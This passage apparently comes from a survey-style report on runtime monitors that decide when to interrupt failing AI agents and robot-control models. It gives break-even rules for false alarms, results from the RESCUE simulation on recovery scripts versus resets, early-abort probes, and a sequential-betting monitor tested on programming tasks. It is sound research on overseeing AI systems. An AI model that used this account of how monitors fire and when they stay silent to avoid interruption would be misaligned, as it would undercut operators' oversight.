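| Qwen 3 8B, simulated household tasks | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |

The break-even rule for alarms on reasoning steps also applies to whole tasks. If interrupting repairs a share r of the runs that would fail and spoils a share d of those that would succeed, it helps when more than d / (r + d) of the runs would otherwise fail. In a trial on 50 household tasks, about 89% failed without interruptions, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The best gain in the trial was 4.7 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the gains were between 1.1 and 2.8 points. A trial this small can show whether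 interrupting is likely to help, but the estimate of d is based on only five or six successful runs.

Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. A single undo often made it abandon a correct answer. Even if the system had interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, the success rate on the questions would have risen by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. For an agent that changes a database, though, a second run needs a fresh copy of the data.

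### The same robot, with and without intervention

Unlike a physical robot, a simulated one can be returned with its surroundings to an exact earlier state. In *RESCUE* (October 2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues used this to measure what acting on an alarm achieves. They ran two models that control a robot arm, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated attempts at moving objects, saving the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps. They then restored saved states and ran several continuations from each, 128,340 in total, either letting the robot carry on or starting a scripted recovery. The script freezes the arm, lowers and releases anything it may be holding, pulls the arm back and returns control to the model.

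A failed attempt counted as recoverable if, at any saved point, a cautious estimate put the robot's chance of finishing in the time left at 50% or more.

| Robot model and conditions | Recoverable if the robot carries on | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 14 of 66 failures | 33 of 66 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 25 of 55 | 25 of 55 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with random movement errors | 50 of 51 | 43 of 51 |
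| OpenVLA-OFT with larger movement errors | 51 of 87 | 41 of 87 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in one setting but lowered it in two others, so whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the system can do in response.

The researchers also calculated the value of a third response, stopping the attempt and resetting the scene. They assumed that a typical successful attempt is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. One of their monitors tracks behaviour and raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for a while. On OpenVLA-OFT in altered scenes, it caught 88% of the failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Each correct alarm therefore saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, which counts the reset and a new attempt, minus the steps the interrupted attempt still needed.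 One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones.

In 1,000 attempts, about 137 would fail. The monitor would catch 121 of them and save 10.8 resets, which offsets fewer than nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts. The break-even false positive rate was therefore 1.0%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would break even at a rate of only about 3%.

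Good detection scores did not imply a benefit. Five common measures of accuracy and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons of cost showed that using a monitor was better than never intervening. The detection scores were also inflated because every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so counting steps alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the progress monitor only on the early part of each attempt, its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

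One type of monitor read the robot model's internal states and ranked attempts well by how likely they were to fail, but its threshold did not carry over to new tasks. It was set to flag 5% of successful attempts and flagged 26.5%. In a setting where 34% of attempts failed, the same type of monitor gave a slight net benefit, because there were more failures to catch and fewer successes to disrupt.

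Triggering the script instead of a reset reduced the overhead from the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, because a false alarm no longer discarded the whole attempt. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than having none in the two main settings.

The researchers then chose the thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold was so high that the monitor never fired on the test data. Never firing adds no cost, while a lower threshold would have added more cost through false alarms than it removed. Only one of the other three combinations appeared to reduce cost, and the reduction was small enough to be chance.

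These losses include time and resets but not damage, because every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time. If a failure could break something or injure someone, interrupting the robot would prevent far more harm, so the operator could accept many more false alarms.

### Waiting for enough evidence

Ending a run early can save a lot of computation when most runs fail. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes on internal states to decide after each of the first six rounds whether to abort. False aborts add up over the rounds, so the method sets the thresholds jointly to keep a chosen share of the successful runs. In the best case, on a crafting game with Qwen 2.5 7B, it saved 60% of the tokens while aiming to keep 90% of the successes, and 45% while aiming to keep 95%. The probes may partly be detecting that a task is hard, which is enough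 to save computation but gives little reason to restart the same task.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a monitor that tracks an agent's behaviour, adds up evidence over many steps, and limits the chance of a false interruption. The monitor learns a short list of rules from past runs, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps", and checks at each step whether any rule applies.

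At each step, the system then bets that the run needs an interruption, starting with a stake of 1. In the experiment, the stake is multiplied by 1.065 if a rule applies at that step and by 0.768 if none does, so one step where no rule applies cancels about four where one does. The system interrupts when the stake reaches 100, but not before step 50. If a rule applies at every step, it interrupts at step 73.

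The multipliers make the bet fair if rules apply 78% of the time. In a run where they apply no more often than that on average, given what has happened so far, the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many times the system checks. The full guarantee has a limit above 1% because the training procedure allows the rules to apply more often in up to a tenth of successful runs, and the proof adds further terms for having learned the rules from limited data. The proof also assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that the results do not depend too much on which runs were in the training data.

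They tested the monitor on 120 programming tasks with Ministral 3 8B, an agent that solved only 22 of them.

| | Without interruptions | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 22 | 19 |
| Failing runs stopped early | 0 of 98 | 29 of 98 |
| Share of completed runs that succeeded | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Tokens used | 100% | 65.5% |

The system raised the share of successful runs by stopping many failures, but it also stopped three of the 22 runs that would have succeeded, so the agent solved three fewer tasks. That is a false positive rate of 13.6%, though with so few successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The agent used about 24% fewer tokens per solved task, which is a benefit if the operator has other tasks to use them on.

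The guarantee covers only the alarm, not whether the action that follows helps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest several actions, such as returning the best result so far, passing the task and its error history to a stronger model, or requiring a different next step. They tested only stopping the run. In one of the three successful runs that the system stopped, the agent edited the setting it was asked about at step 19, and the system ended the run at step 73. That success might have been preserved if the edited files were kept, but not if they were discarded.

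Their system also waits for the agent's current commands to finish before it stops the run, so in the database example the agent would have deleted the fifth batch before the interruption took effect. That deletion avoids duplicates if the copy was sound but loses the records if it was faulty.
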